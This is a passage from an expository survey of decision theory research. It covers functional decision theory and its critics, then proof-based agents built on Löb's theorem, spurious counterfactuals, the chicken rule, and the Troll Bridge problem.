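*Operationalizing FDT*, an online post that tries to fill these gaps, points out that even the do operator is ambiguous in a logical graph, because the agent may already have observed something downstream of its act. This cannot happen in an ordinary causal graph, where everything downstream of the act lies in the future. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, whether the agent reaches the city depends on whether its algorithm pays, but the agent may already be in the city when it decides.

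An agent that cuts the links into its decision but remembers that it is in the city will see no benefit in paying. To pay without an earlier commitment, it has to forget the downstream facts as well. But once it forgets them, it is no longer obvious that it needs to cut the links, because it could condition on its decision, as EDT does.

*Operationalizing FDT* separates these possibilities with a logical version of XOR blackmail. Early in life, the agent finds a proof that exactly one of two things will happen: it will die soon, or it will set fire to $10. In the logical graph, dying does not depend on burning the money. The choices about cutting and forgetting give four options:

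| | Remember downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver, keeps the $10 |
| Leave incoming links | Doesn't pay the driver (this is EDT) | Pays the driver, burns the $10 |

The post leaves open which of the two options on the right is better. Both give the same answer in the termite letter case. Whether the letter arrives depends on how the agent would respond to it, so under either option the agent disregards its arrival and refuses to pay. The options give different answers in the $10 case, but that case may be impossible. An agent that doesn't update on observations could hardly come to know that it will either burn the money or die, unless burning the money and dying were logically connected after all.

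The post's final procedure avoids all updating on observations, because updating can lead an agent to count its copies twice. Suppose an experimenter wakes a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. On one common view, she should consider tails twice as likely as heads whenever she wakes. If she also credits her decision with what she does at both wakings, she counts the extra waking again and bets on tails at odds of 4 to 1. EDT has this problem, and FDT seems to have it too, because both credit one decision with the acts of many copies.

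### Where the arrows might come from

Statisticians can partly recover a causal graph from patterns of conditional independence. For example, if rain makes both the pavement and the lawn wet, the two are correlated, but once we know whether it rained, learning about one doesn't help us predict the other. *Operationalizing FDT* explores whether logical causality can be defined in the same way, and considers three sources for the patterns.

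The agent's own beliefs might show which mathematical facts depend on which others. An agent with limited computing power has to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that it hasn't worked out, and under these probabilities, some facts will be independent of others. But facts the agent already knows have probabilities of 0 or 1, which reveal no such patterns. The agent would have to rewind its beliefs to a time before it knew those facts, and an ordinary model of the world may not allow that.

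A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. If the agent used one, rewinding could be defined as consulting the probabilities from an earlier step.

The last candidate works even for facts that the agent knows. It is based on the length K(X) of the shortest program that prints a string X. Two strings share information if K(X) + K(Y) is greater than the length of the shortest program that prints both. By analogy, two mathematical facts are dependent if their shortest proofs share some structure, so that proving one helps to prove the other. The post would extend this from proofs to heuristic arguments, since people often become confident of a statement without a proof. A commenter objected that the measure leaves out negative dependence, in which one fact makes another less likely, because having a proof of one statement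 can't make another harder to prove.

Conditional independence also doesn't always reveal which way an arrow points, since different graphs can fit the same probabilities. The post's answer is that real graphs have so many variables that some pattern will probably settle the direction. This is least convincing for a perfect predictor. If the prediction always equals the function's output, every other variable has exactly the same statistical relation to both, so no such pattern can tell them apart. Yet the direction determines the agent's choice, because if the arrow ran from the prediction to the output, setting the output would cut the arrow and the agent would take both boxes.

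The suggested procedure is to guess the graph intuitively, then revise it if it doesn't fit the patterns of independence. The arrow from the function to the prediction comes from this initial guess.

### Refusing a blackmailer

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms. His simplest objection is that some of FDT's recommendations are "insane". Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a one-time payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz answers that you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

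Whether FDT refuses blackmail depends on the blackmailer's error rate and the amounts of money at stake. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the demand is $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If there is a 0.0009 probability that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for someone who would pay, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. FDT therefore refuses, even though an agent who has received the demand knows that the blackmailer has made that mistake. FDT pays if the error rate is above one in a thousand. If the demand is $1 and the damage is the same, FDT refuses only if the error rate is below one in a million.

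A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that if the blackmailer never errs, someone who would refuse never receives the demand, so the ruin Schwarz describes can't happen. If the blackmailer sometimes errs, refusers still do better on average. Schwarz had a fallible blackmailer in mind, and he doesn't accept average outcomes as the right test. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

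His case Procreation is harder to answer. An agent is deciding whether to have children. Having them would make his life miserable, though he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the agent probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. FDT agents in this position therefore lead much worse lives than CDT agents.

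The same commenter objected that the father must have reasoned about his own father in the same way, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason. That would rule out a version where every generation is certain to match the last, but Schwarz had specified only a significant probability. A defender could say instead that FDT agents do better on average if the average includes people who would never have been born under another policy. Whether to include them is an ethical question that decision theory does not answer. A defender also cannot easily dismiss the father as irrelevant, because his decision is related to the agent's much as a twin's is in the prisoner's dilemma.

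Schwarz also questions whether FDT's impossible suppositions leave the agent with usable probabilities. An agent that supposes a function returns something other than its actual output presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the supposition is false, so the agent's probabilities are no longer consistent with logic. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from more basic principles of preference, applies to FDT as easily as to CDT.

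Another worry is that supposing a different output for one problem might also change FDT's output for another. FDT could then recommend an act in the first problem because of the benefits of doing something else in the second. The formula sets only the first output, so whether the second changes depends on the graph.

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a particular act. Such agents exist in some possible worlds, and a predictor would have treated them accordingly. This works well for a predictor that examines whoever is standing in front of the boxes, but it doesn't settle what to suppose about a twin elsewhere that runs the agent's actual program.

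*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post by a self-described "published academic decision theorist", grants that FDT may be underdefined. It proposes a "pragmatic" variant meant to avoid the problems that Schwarz and the philosopher William MacAskill raise.

### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) begins from the principle of guaranteed payoffs, which is that an agent certain of what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and describes a case in which FDT doesn't.

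An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. The version in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* gives the predictor an error rate of one in a trillion trillion and makes the agent the last person in the universe, so the choice will not affect any later prediction. FDT recommends taking the left box.

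An agent that would take the left box even if it saw a bomb there will almost never see one. It dies with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that would take the right box almost always sees a bomb in the left one and pays $100. If death is as bad as losing D dollars, the left-box policy is better when 10⁻²⁴ × D is less than 100, which means D is less than 10²⁶.

Defenders of FDT reply that MacAskill evaluates the policy only in the one case where it fails. They compare the agent to a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost, though losing was extremely unlikely. This comparison supports having the policy more than carrying it out, because the gambler can do nothing about the loss, whereas the agent can still take the right-hand box and live.

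Part of the answer depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, the predictor was testing how the agent responds to an empty box. FDT then recommends taking the left box if it is empty and the right box if the agent sees a bomb in the left one. The case challenges FDT only if the predictor tests the response to seeing a bomb, as *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* specifies.

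The predictor must also be fallible. A perfect predictor would never leave a bomb for someone who would take the left box, so FDT's recommendation would concern an input that only the simulation receives.

Anyone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay the driver has already rejected the principle of guaranteed payoffs, because in the city the agent knows what paying and refusing will bring. Someone might still distinguish the two cases, because hitchhikers who are disposed to pay usually reach the city and do pay, while agents who would take the left box almost never face a bomb. An agent that does face one has learned that it is in the rare case where its policy kills it. FDT gives this difference no weight beyond its effect on the average payoff.

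### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case for FDT on how well its agents do. They accept that no theory wins everywhere, since someone could always pay people to follow EDT or punish them for following FDT. They limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does, or would do, in the problem at hand. They know of no intuitively fair problem where FDT does worse than a rival, but they have no precise definition of fairness. Requiring that outcomes depend only on behaviour is not enough, because a rule that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent meets that requirement and still singles out FDT agents.

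Schwarz objects that the idea of fairness is not neutral between decision theories. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the payoff depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, ignoring how the agent came to face each one. On that measure, CDT agents do better when they meet a blackmailer or see a full transparent box.

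The comparison has to hold the situation fixed, though, rather than include everyone who faces the choice. Among people who receive the termite letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, so their followers look much poorer than EDT's, although refusing did them no harm.

Schwarz accepts that what kind of agent an engineer should build is also a sensible question. He would build a CDT agent with different preferences. If the agent cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own, CDT recommends cooperating. If it is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer, CDT recommends refusing. Such an agent would get many of the benefits claimed for FDT without a new theory, though it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

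Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, argues that claims about which theory performs best mean little without an explicit measure of performance. He ranks theories by the average utility E(U(d)) that would result if a policymaker made a whole population follow a theory d, perhaps through education. If a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends, and the agents' beliefs are correct, CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone choose the same act.

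In Newcomb's problem, a theory can also affect utility through the prediction. Let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Adopting CDT gains x for each agent and loses zΔ on average, so CDT wins if

Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, so one-boxers win if changing the population's theory moves the prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Sjölander does not evaluate FDT by name, but he assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same predictions, so his result for EDT also applies to any theory that has everyone take one box.

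The predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine Δ. A predictor might do very well by looking at people's age, sex and education. If a policymaker then taught everyone a different decision theory, these features and the predictions would stay the same, so Δ would be zero, which favours CDT. A predictor that observes eye movements or neural activity might detect the change. One that runs the agent's program certainly would, so Δ is 1 and one-boxers do better.

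This measure ranks theories by what would happen if people adopted them before the prediction. Defenders of CDT accept that people would benefit from becoming one-boxers before the prediction, so they can agree with all of these figures and still take both boxes.

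## Deriving consequences by proof search

FDT needs someone to draw a graph of what depends on the agent's decision, whereas a proof-based agent works directly from the source code of the world program. It looks for a formal proof of what the world program would return for each of its possible outputs. Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent doesn't need to be shown where it is in the world, because a proof that an output leads to a certain outcome covers every place where that output matters. The difficulty is that the axioms may also prove things about the agent, including which options it will not take.

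### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Its statements are only about natural numbers, but we can encode any string of symbols, including a program's text, as a number. "A() = 1" then becomes a very long statement about numbers. So does "PA proves S", because a proof is also a string and checking it is mechanical. PA can therefore prove things about programs, and even about programs that search for PA proofs.

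PA is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent system can still prove something false. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove even its own consistency.

Logicians write □S for "PA proves S". Three facts about □ are enough for what follows:

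- If PA proves S, then PA also proves □S, because it can verify the proof.
- PA proves that if □(S → T) and □S, then □T.
- PA proves that if □S, then □□S.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in the 1950s, is that if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S. This may be surprising, because □S → S means only that S is true if PA proves it.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then S". Assume that PA proves □S → S.

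1. If PA proves L, it also proves □L, and from L and □L it can derive S. PA can verify this argument, so it proves □L → □S.
2. Combining this with the assumption, PA proves □L → S.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so PA proves L, and therefore also □L.
4. From □L and □L → S, PA proves S.

The theorem matters here because S can be a statement about what an agent will do. Suppose an agent's design ensures that it takes a particular action if PA proves that it will. If PA can prove this about the design, then by Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the action. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives this kind of self-reference as the reason the institute's researchers cite Löb so often, since an algorithm has to treat its own output as part of the universe.

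### An agent that acts on theorems

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "A() = a implies world() = u", then takes the action with the highest u it has proved. In Newcomb's program, both theorems it needs have short proofs. Substituting 1 for A() in the text of world() gives 1,000,000, and substituting 2 gives 1,000. The substitution changes the predictor's call as well as the agent's, because A() stands for the same number wherever it occurs.

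If PA is sound and the length limit leaves room for some extra steps, the agent cannot also prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If PA proved two different payoffs for the same option, it would also prove that choosing the option leads to a contradiction, and hence to any payoff at all, including one higher than all the others. The agent would find that proof and choose the option. But PA would have proved that the agent does not choose it, so PA would be unsound. The agent therefore finds only the two straightforward theorems and takes one box.

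We can use this argument to predict the agent, but the agent can't use it to predict itself, because the argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA can't prove. So the agent can have complete source code for itself and the world and still never derive a contradiction from supposing that it takes both boxes.

One commenter asked what the proof search adds if we can see every call to the agent in the text of world(), since we could replace each call with a constant, run the program, and choose the constant that gives the highest utility. Slepnev, who wrote the post, agreed that the search adds little in such cases. The search helps when the calls are disguised. For example, the world program might call agent1() for the prediction and agent2() for the act, while the agent has its own code under the name agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three return the same value, it decides as before.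 This addresses the problem of recognizing copies that made FDT's graph hard to construct, though only for copies that are provably equivalent.

### The five-and-ten problem

That agent takes the highest payoff it can prove. An agent that accepts the first payoff it proves for each option can fail even without a predictor. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10:

```
def world():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
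    return 10
```

For each option, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one for which PA proves the conditional. Its list for the $5 option starts with 5, and its list for the $10 option starts with 0. It then takes the option with the higher recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives a derivation of what happens next. In slightly expanded form, with S standing for "A() = 5", it runs:

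1. PA proves "if A() = 5, then world() = 5" from the text of world().
2. The agent tests 5 first for the $5 option, so it records 5.
3. Suppose that PA proves S.
4. Then PA also proves "A() ≠ 10", because A returns only one value.
5. PA therefore proves "if A() = 10, then world() = 0", because the "if" part is provably false.
6. The agent tests 0 first for the $10 option, so it records 0.
7. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5, and S is true.
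8. PA can prove every step from line 3 to line 7, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S".
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
10. PA is sound, so the agent takes the $5.

The agent has a valid proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. The theorem is true as a material conditional because the agent doesn't take the $10, but the agent takes the $5 instead only because it found this proof.

LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses "spurious" for evaluations that are too low and are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. Evaluations that are too high are less dangerous. If PA proved that one option had a higher payoff than any other, and the agent acted on the proof, the agent would receive that payoff unless PA were unsound.

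The problem can arise even when the agent doesn't test payoffs in a strange order. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a separate program searches for proofs and gives one to the agent. The agent takes an action if it receives a valid proof that the action is best. Action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. The program looks for a proof of X, the statement that action 1 pays 5 and that if the agent does anything else, it gets at most 5. If X has a proof, the program finds it, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves X, and the agent gets 5.

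The same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof that action 2 is better must include that calculation, while the spurious proof can omit it, so a searcher that tries short proofs first might find the spurious one. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same proof would lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason. A valid proof is therefore not necessarily safe to act on.

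### Playing chicken with the universe

A limit on proof length is arbitrary, since nothing in the world program determines what it should be. In December 2011, Slepnev and Nesov removed the limit in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. To find out whether PA proves S, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches through all PA proofs and stops if it finds a proof of S.

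The agent works in three steps:

```
def A():
    for a in actions:
        if PA proves "A() != a":
            return a
    for a in actions:
        find a u for which PA proves "A() = a implies world() = u"
        (give up if there is none)
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first step is the chicken rule, which Nesov had formulated in spring 2011 as the advice to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it at once. If PA is sound, it therefore never proves this about any action, and the step's only effect is to prevent such proofs.

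Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that PA proves that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000, which follows from the code of world() alone.

By the second lemma, PA proves no other payoffs. Suppose it proved that one-boxing pays 42. Together with the first lemma, this would show that one-boxing leads to a contradiction, so PA would prove "A() ≠ 1". The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, and PA would have proved something false. The same argument applies to two-boxing. So if PA is sound, the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1.

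Slepnev originally wrote in the post that a spurious proof would make PA inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. PA cannot prove the second lemma. If it could, it would also prove "A() = 1" and therefore "A() ≠ 2", so the chicken rule would make the agent return 2.

The agent is optimal in the limited sense that it returns the action with the highest payoff if PA proves a payoff for every action. Provability can identify this action where truth alone couldn't, as long as PA doesn't prove which actions the agent doesn't take.

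This doesn't show that the other option would really have paid the proved amount. A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* observed that the agent's reasoning guarantees the payoff of the action it takes, but that "if the agent had done otherwise" has no clear meaning outside the algorithm. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept both lemmas and still say the agent left $1,000 behind.

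The chicken rule also has a drawback, since the agent deliberately limits what PA can prove about it. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying and adds that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule.

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested instead proving things about a world where the agent has a small chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random, so that every option would have a positive probability. But the program for Newcomb's problem calls A() twice. If both calls always share the same random result, one-boxing goes with a full box, as intended. If their randomness is independent and the agent normally takes both boxes, an agent that one-boxes by accident will usually find the box empty. Slepnev considered it unrealistic to assume that separate copies share their randomness.

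### Agents that know their own search order

The derivation in the five-and-ten problem requires PA to prove facts about the order in which the agent tests payoffs. Benson-Tilsen worked out what agents do when they have a halting oracle and a known search order but no chicken rule. The payoff depends only on the action, and PA can prove the true payoff of whichever action the agent takes.

Such an agent records either an action's true payoff or the first payoff on its list for that action. If PA proves any payoff other than the true one, it also proves that the agent doesn't take the action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, and the agent records the first one on its list.

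Benson-Tilsen's main theorem identifies the action the agent takes from these two numbers for each option. With two options, the agent takes the worse one if both its true payoff and the first payoff on its list are higher than the first payoff on the list for the better option. For the $5 and $10, the theorem gives:

| First payoff tested for the $5 | First payoff tested for the $10 | What the agent takes |
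|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

In the second row, an agent that breaks ties in favor of the $10 correctly takes the $10. This follows from Löb's theorem, because if PA proved that the agent takes the $10, the agent would record 0 for the $5, and the $10 would win or tie, so the agent would take it.

A designer who knows the true payoffs could pick a search order that works, but wouldn't need the agent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that, given only the possible actions and payoffs, the only search order that guarantees the best result tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. This order is a form of the chicken rule, because any action that PA proves the agent won't take gets the highest possible score, so the agent has to take an action with that score. If the score were spurious, PA would be unsound, and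 if it were genuine, the agent would get the best possible result anyway.

The result applies to agents that can settle every question of provability and can prove facts about their own search. It doesn't show that an agent with limited reasoning also needs the rule. Benson-Tilsen takes it as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, so that agents don't automatically have access to every consequence of what they know.

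### Versions in provability logic

Provability logic makes these agents simpler to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes it as a modal logic for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. The logic replaces long statements about programs with single letters, and keeps the logical connectives and the provability operator □.

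*From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a small example. A world pays 10 if the agent takes action a₁, and 5 otherwise. The agent takes a₁ if PA proves that doing so leads to 10, and otherwise takes a₂. Let a stand for "the agent takes a₁" and u for "the payoff is 10". The two programs then become two equivalences:

u ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → u)

Since u is equivalent to a, the second line becomes a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a for any a, so a is true and the agent takes a₁.

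More generally, the combined formula for the agent's action has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, if every reference to that action in the formula is inside a □. An ordinary computer can find the solution and check whether it is true, so working out what these agents do doesn't require a halting oracle. The restriction can be interpreted as allowing the world program to run the agent, but allowing the agent only to prove things about the world program, because neither would finish if each ran the other.

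These versions can also drop the explicit chicken rule. The agent described by Soares and Fallenstein goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it checks its actions and takes the first that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no such action for any outcome, it takes a default action. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome is a payoff of 3, from defecting while the twin cooperates. PA can't prove that either action leads to it. The next best is a payoff of 2, and PA proves that cooperating leads to it, so the agent cooperates.

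The order of the search makes an explicit chicken rule unnecessary. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which would make PA unsound, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Spurious proofs can therefore exist only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway. In that case, PA may be able to prove which action the agent takes, which is never possible under the explicit rule.

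The method fails when an agent applies it to a program other than itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low, in a world where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that this program never returns Med, and hence that if it returned Med, the payoff would be 3. An agent that checks Med before High will conclude that Med is the program's best option. This kind of proof search is therefore not a general account of logical counterfactuals. It works for an agent's own options because the agent acts on the proofs it finds.

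### Optimality and "evil" problems

Researchers have proved that agents of this type do well on a class of fair problems, those in which PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares a best-outcome-first agent with any rival decision theory that provability logic can describe. If the agent's axioms are true and strong enough to prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets, the agent does at least as well as the rival.

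The proof follows the agent's search. If the agent reaches the rival's outcome and action, it can prove that the action leads to the outcome, because the problem is fair. It therefore takes either that action or one it found earlier, which leads to an outcome at least as good. The same result holds for agents that use the explicit chicken rule.

The extra axioms don't have to be about the problem. Adding a strong enough consistency statement will do. The weakest consistency statement is that PA is consistent, the next is that PA remains consistent with that statement added, and so on.

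However, no fixed set of axioms is strong enough for every fair problem. For any decision theory T, there is an "evil" problem in which the world program computes the action T would take in that same problem. It pays $5 to an agent that takes that action and $10 to an agent that takes any other. The payoff depends only on the action, so the problem is fair by the definition above. An agent that follows T gets $5, while a program that simply outputs a different action gets $10.

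This is compatible with the optimality result. Each fair problem has a set of true axioms strong enough to solve it, but no set is strong enough for every fair problem. An agent with stronger axioms can prove what an agent with weaker axioms does in the weaker agent's evil problem, and can then do the opposite.

Whether the agent that gets $5 has made a mistake is also debatable. If its output had been different, the world program would have calculated a different output for T too and still paid $5. The agent loses only in comparison with a different program. Whether an agent could have done better therefore depends on whether we imagine its own function giving a different output or another program replacing it.

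Outside the class of fair problems, no agent of this type can always succeed, even in some simple cases. Suppose an agent gets a prize in one world if PA proves that it takes action a, and in another if PA proves that it takes action b. Each world can be won by an agent that always takes the rewarded action. To win in both, an agent would have to act differently in the two worlds, and PA would have to prove that it does. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every question about provability would have the answer "yes" and the agent would do the same thing in both worlds. A proof that the agent acts differently would therefore prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

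The chicken rule can also make an agent misjudge its options, even when the rule is only implicit in the search order. Suppose a safe action pays $5, and a risky action pays $10, or nothing if PA proves that the agent will not take it. Since PA is sound, any agent that takes the risky action gets $10, but the best-outcome-first agent takes the safe one.

The reason is another application of Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement "if the agent takes the risky action, then PA proves that it doesn't". Suppose PA proves C. Then PA proves that the risky action pays nothing. The agent takes the risky action only if it has proved that the action pays $10 or proved that it pays $5, because otherwise it stops when it proves that the safe action pays $5. Either proof would contradict the proof that the risky action pays nothing, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take it. So C is true if PA proves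 it. PA can prove this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

PA thus proves that the risky action has a payoff of zero, and proves no other payoff for it. The agent appears to know the payoff of both actions, but the zero for the risky action applies only if PA is inconsistent. The Troll Bridge problem depends on the same kind of reasoning.

### Risks and unprovable payoffs

All these agents need to prove a theorem about the result of an action. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $10 if a random coin lands heads. No theorem establishes whether buying the ticket will make the agent richer. One solution is to write the world program so that it returns the average payoff, here $4. PA can prove this figure, so the agent can compare it with the $0 it gets for not buying. The same method handles counterfactual mugging.

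This requires the odds to be part of the program. It doesn't help an agent that has to estimate them, or one that is uncertain about mathematics. For example, someone might offer the agent odds of 100 to 1 that the trillionth digit of pi is even. If the agent's search ends before it can calculate that digit, it has no theorem to act on, even though the bet is worth taking.

Even with a halting oracle, some actions may have no provable payoff. In that case Slepnev's agent gives up, and the best-outcome-first agent may take its default action. A commenter suggested treating every unproved payoff as zero. Slepnev agreed that this would let the agent choose but wasn't comfortable calling the choice optimal, since such cases often come from games between players with different positions. Soares and Fallenstein likewise expect proofs to be missing when other agents are searching for proofs about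 what the agent will do. Some of these games do have good solutions. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) constructs agents that cooperate on the basis of proofs about each other, even when their source code differs.

An agent could instead use probabilities, estimating how likely each payoff is for each action and choosing the action with the highest expected utility. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* showed that accurate estimates would not be enough. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, but the agent gives 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". It takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, so rewarding the agent's estimates for agreeing with the truth would not correct its mistake.

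An agent that instead conditions on its action, as EDT does, must still handle actions with probability zero. Benson-Tilsen considers a chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. In one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, however, the rule may raise that probability only to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

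## The Troll Bridge problem and proof length

The chicken rule stops PA from proving spurious counterfactuals. Another approach lets PA prove conflicting payoffs for an action and uses proof length to decide which is genuine. Scott Garrabrant proposed this at a decision theory workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He conjectured that if "if φ, then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ.

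Newcomb's program shows the appeal of using proof length. Suppose A() is 1, but computing it takes a million steps. PA can still prove "if A() = 2, then world() = 1,000" in a few lines, and this is the answer a one-boxer wants. The obvious way to prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 is to follow all million steps, conclude that A() is not 2, and use the principle of explosion.

Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" and "genuine" undefined and offered only a sufficient condition for a counterfactual to be genuine. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false. When they couldn't find a counterexample, they began calling it the "Trolljecture".

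### When the shorter proof is the wrong one

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, and he gives a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

PA is consistent, as far as anyone knows, so action 1 should pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0. Slightly rearranged, the argument is:

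1. Suppose that A() = 1. By the agent's code, PA must prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
2. PA can verify that proof, and the code returns 1 whenever such a proof exists, so PA also proves "A() = 1".
3. PA therefore proves "U() = 10".
4. U() is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do this only if it is inconsistent.
6. If PA is inconsistent, action 1 pays 0.

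PA cannot prove that action 1 yields anything other than 0, because it cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the one the agent is looking for, so the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that action 1 would really have yielded 0. By the same argument, it implies that arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

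The problem remains when PA can prove both payoffs for action 1. Suppose the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols. PA can then prove that action 1 yields 10, with a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. Any such proof must be longer than n symbols, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 has a length that grows only logarithmically with n. A large enough n therefore makes the proof of the wrong payoff shorter than any proof of the right one, by any margin we choose.

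Eisenstat blames the first line of the argument, which reasons from the action back to its cause. The agent acts because its search succeeded, so it is valid to infer a successful search from the action. But when we ask what an action would lead to, we don't mean to include what it implies about its causes. Causal models exclude such inferences by removing the arrows that point into the action. Eisenstat's example shows that logic has no good equivalent of this step yet.

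PA proves a definite answer about action 1. Eisenstat found that this can't be explained by saying that counterfactuals depend on what a reasoner knows and that PA can't prove its own consistency, because ignorance would leave PA with no answer.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the conjecture by adding the consistency of PA to the premises. In Eisenstat's example, the premises are now that PA is consistent and that A() = 1. Together they are contradictory, so every payoff can be proved from them, but the correct payoff, 10, has a shorter proof than 0. It follows in a few steps from the text of U(), while a proof of 0 has to use Gödel's theorem.

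The revised method scores a statement close to 1 if its proof is much shorter than the proof of its negation. It gives confident answers only when the contradiction in the premises is hard to reach. That seems right when we suppose that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, since the known proof of the theorem is very long. It fits less well with the history of set theory. Mathematicians were able to reason sensibly from axioms that led quickly to Russell's paradox because they hadn't noticed the paradox.

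Eisenstat refuted the revised conjecture too. In *a new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, he comments that this second counterexample was not deep, because it is easy to write statements that are hard to evaluate. Some work on the idea has continued, including *Counterfactual Induction*, which builds a system that uses proof length and a generalized notion of probability to give well-defined answers about impossible worlds.

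### Crossing the bridge

Eisenstat's example became better known as Troll Bridge, after Abram Demski explained it in a post called *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also stay off the bridge and wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up. The payoffs are:

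```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        return -10 if PA is inconsistent else 10
    return 0
```

Like Soares and Fallenstein's agent, this one searches for proofs of the best payoff first, so it has an implicit chicken rule. For each payoff, it looks for a proof that crossing yields it before looking for a proof that staying does.

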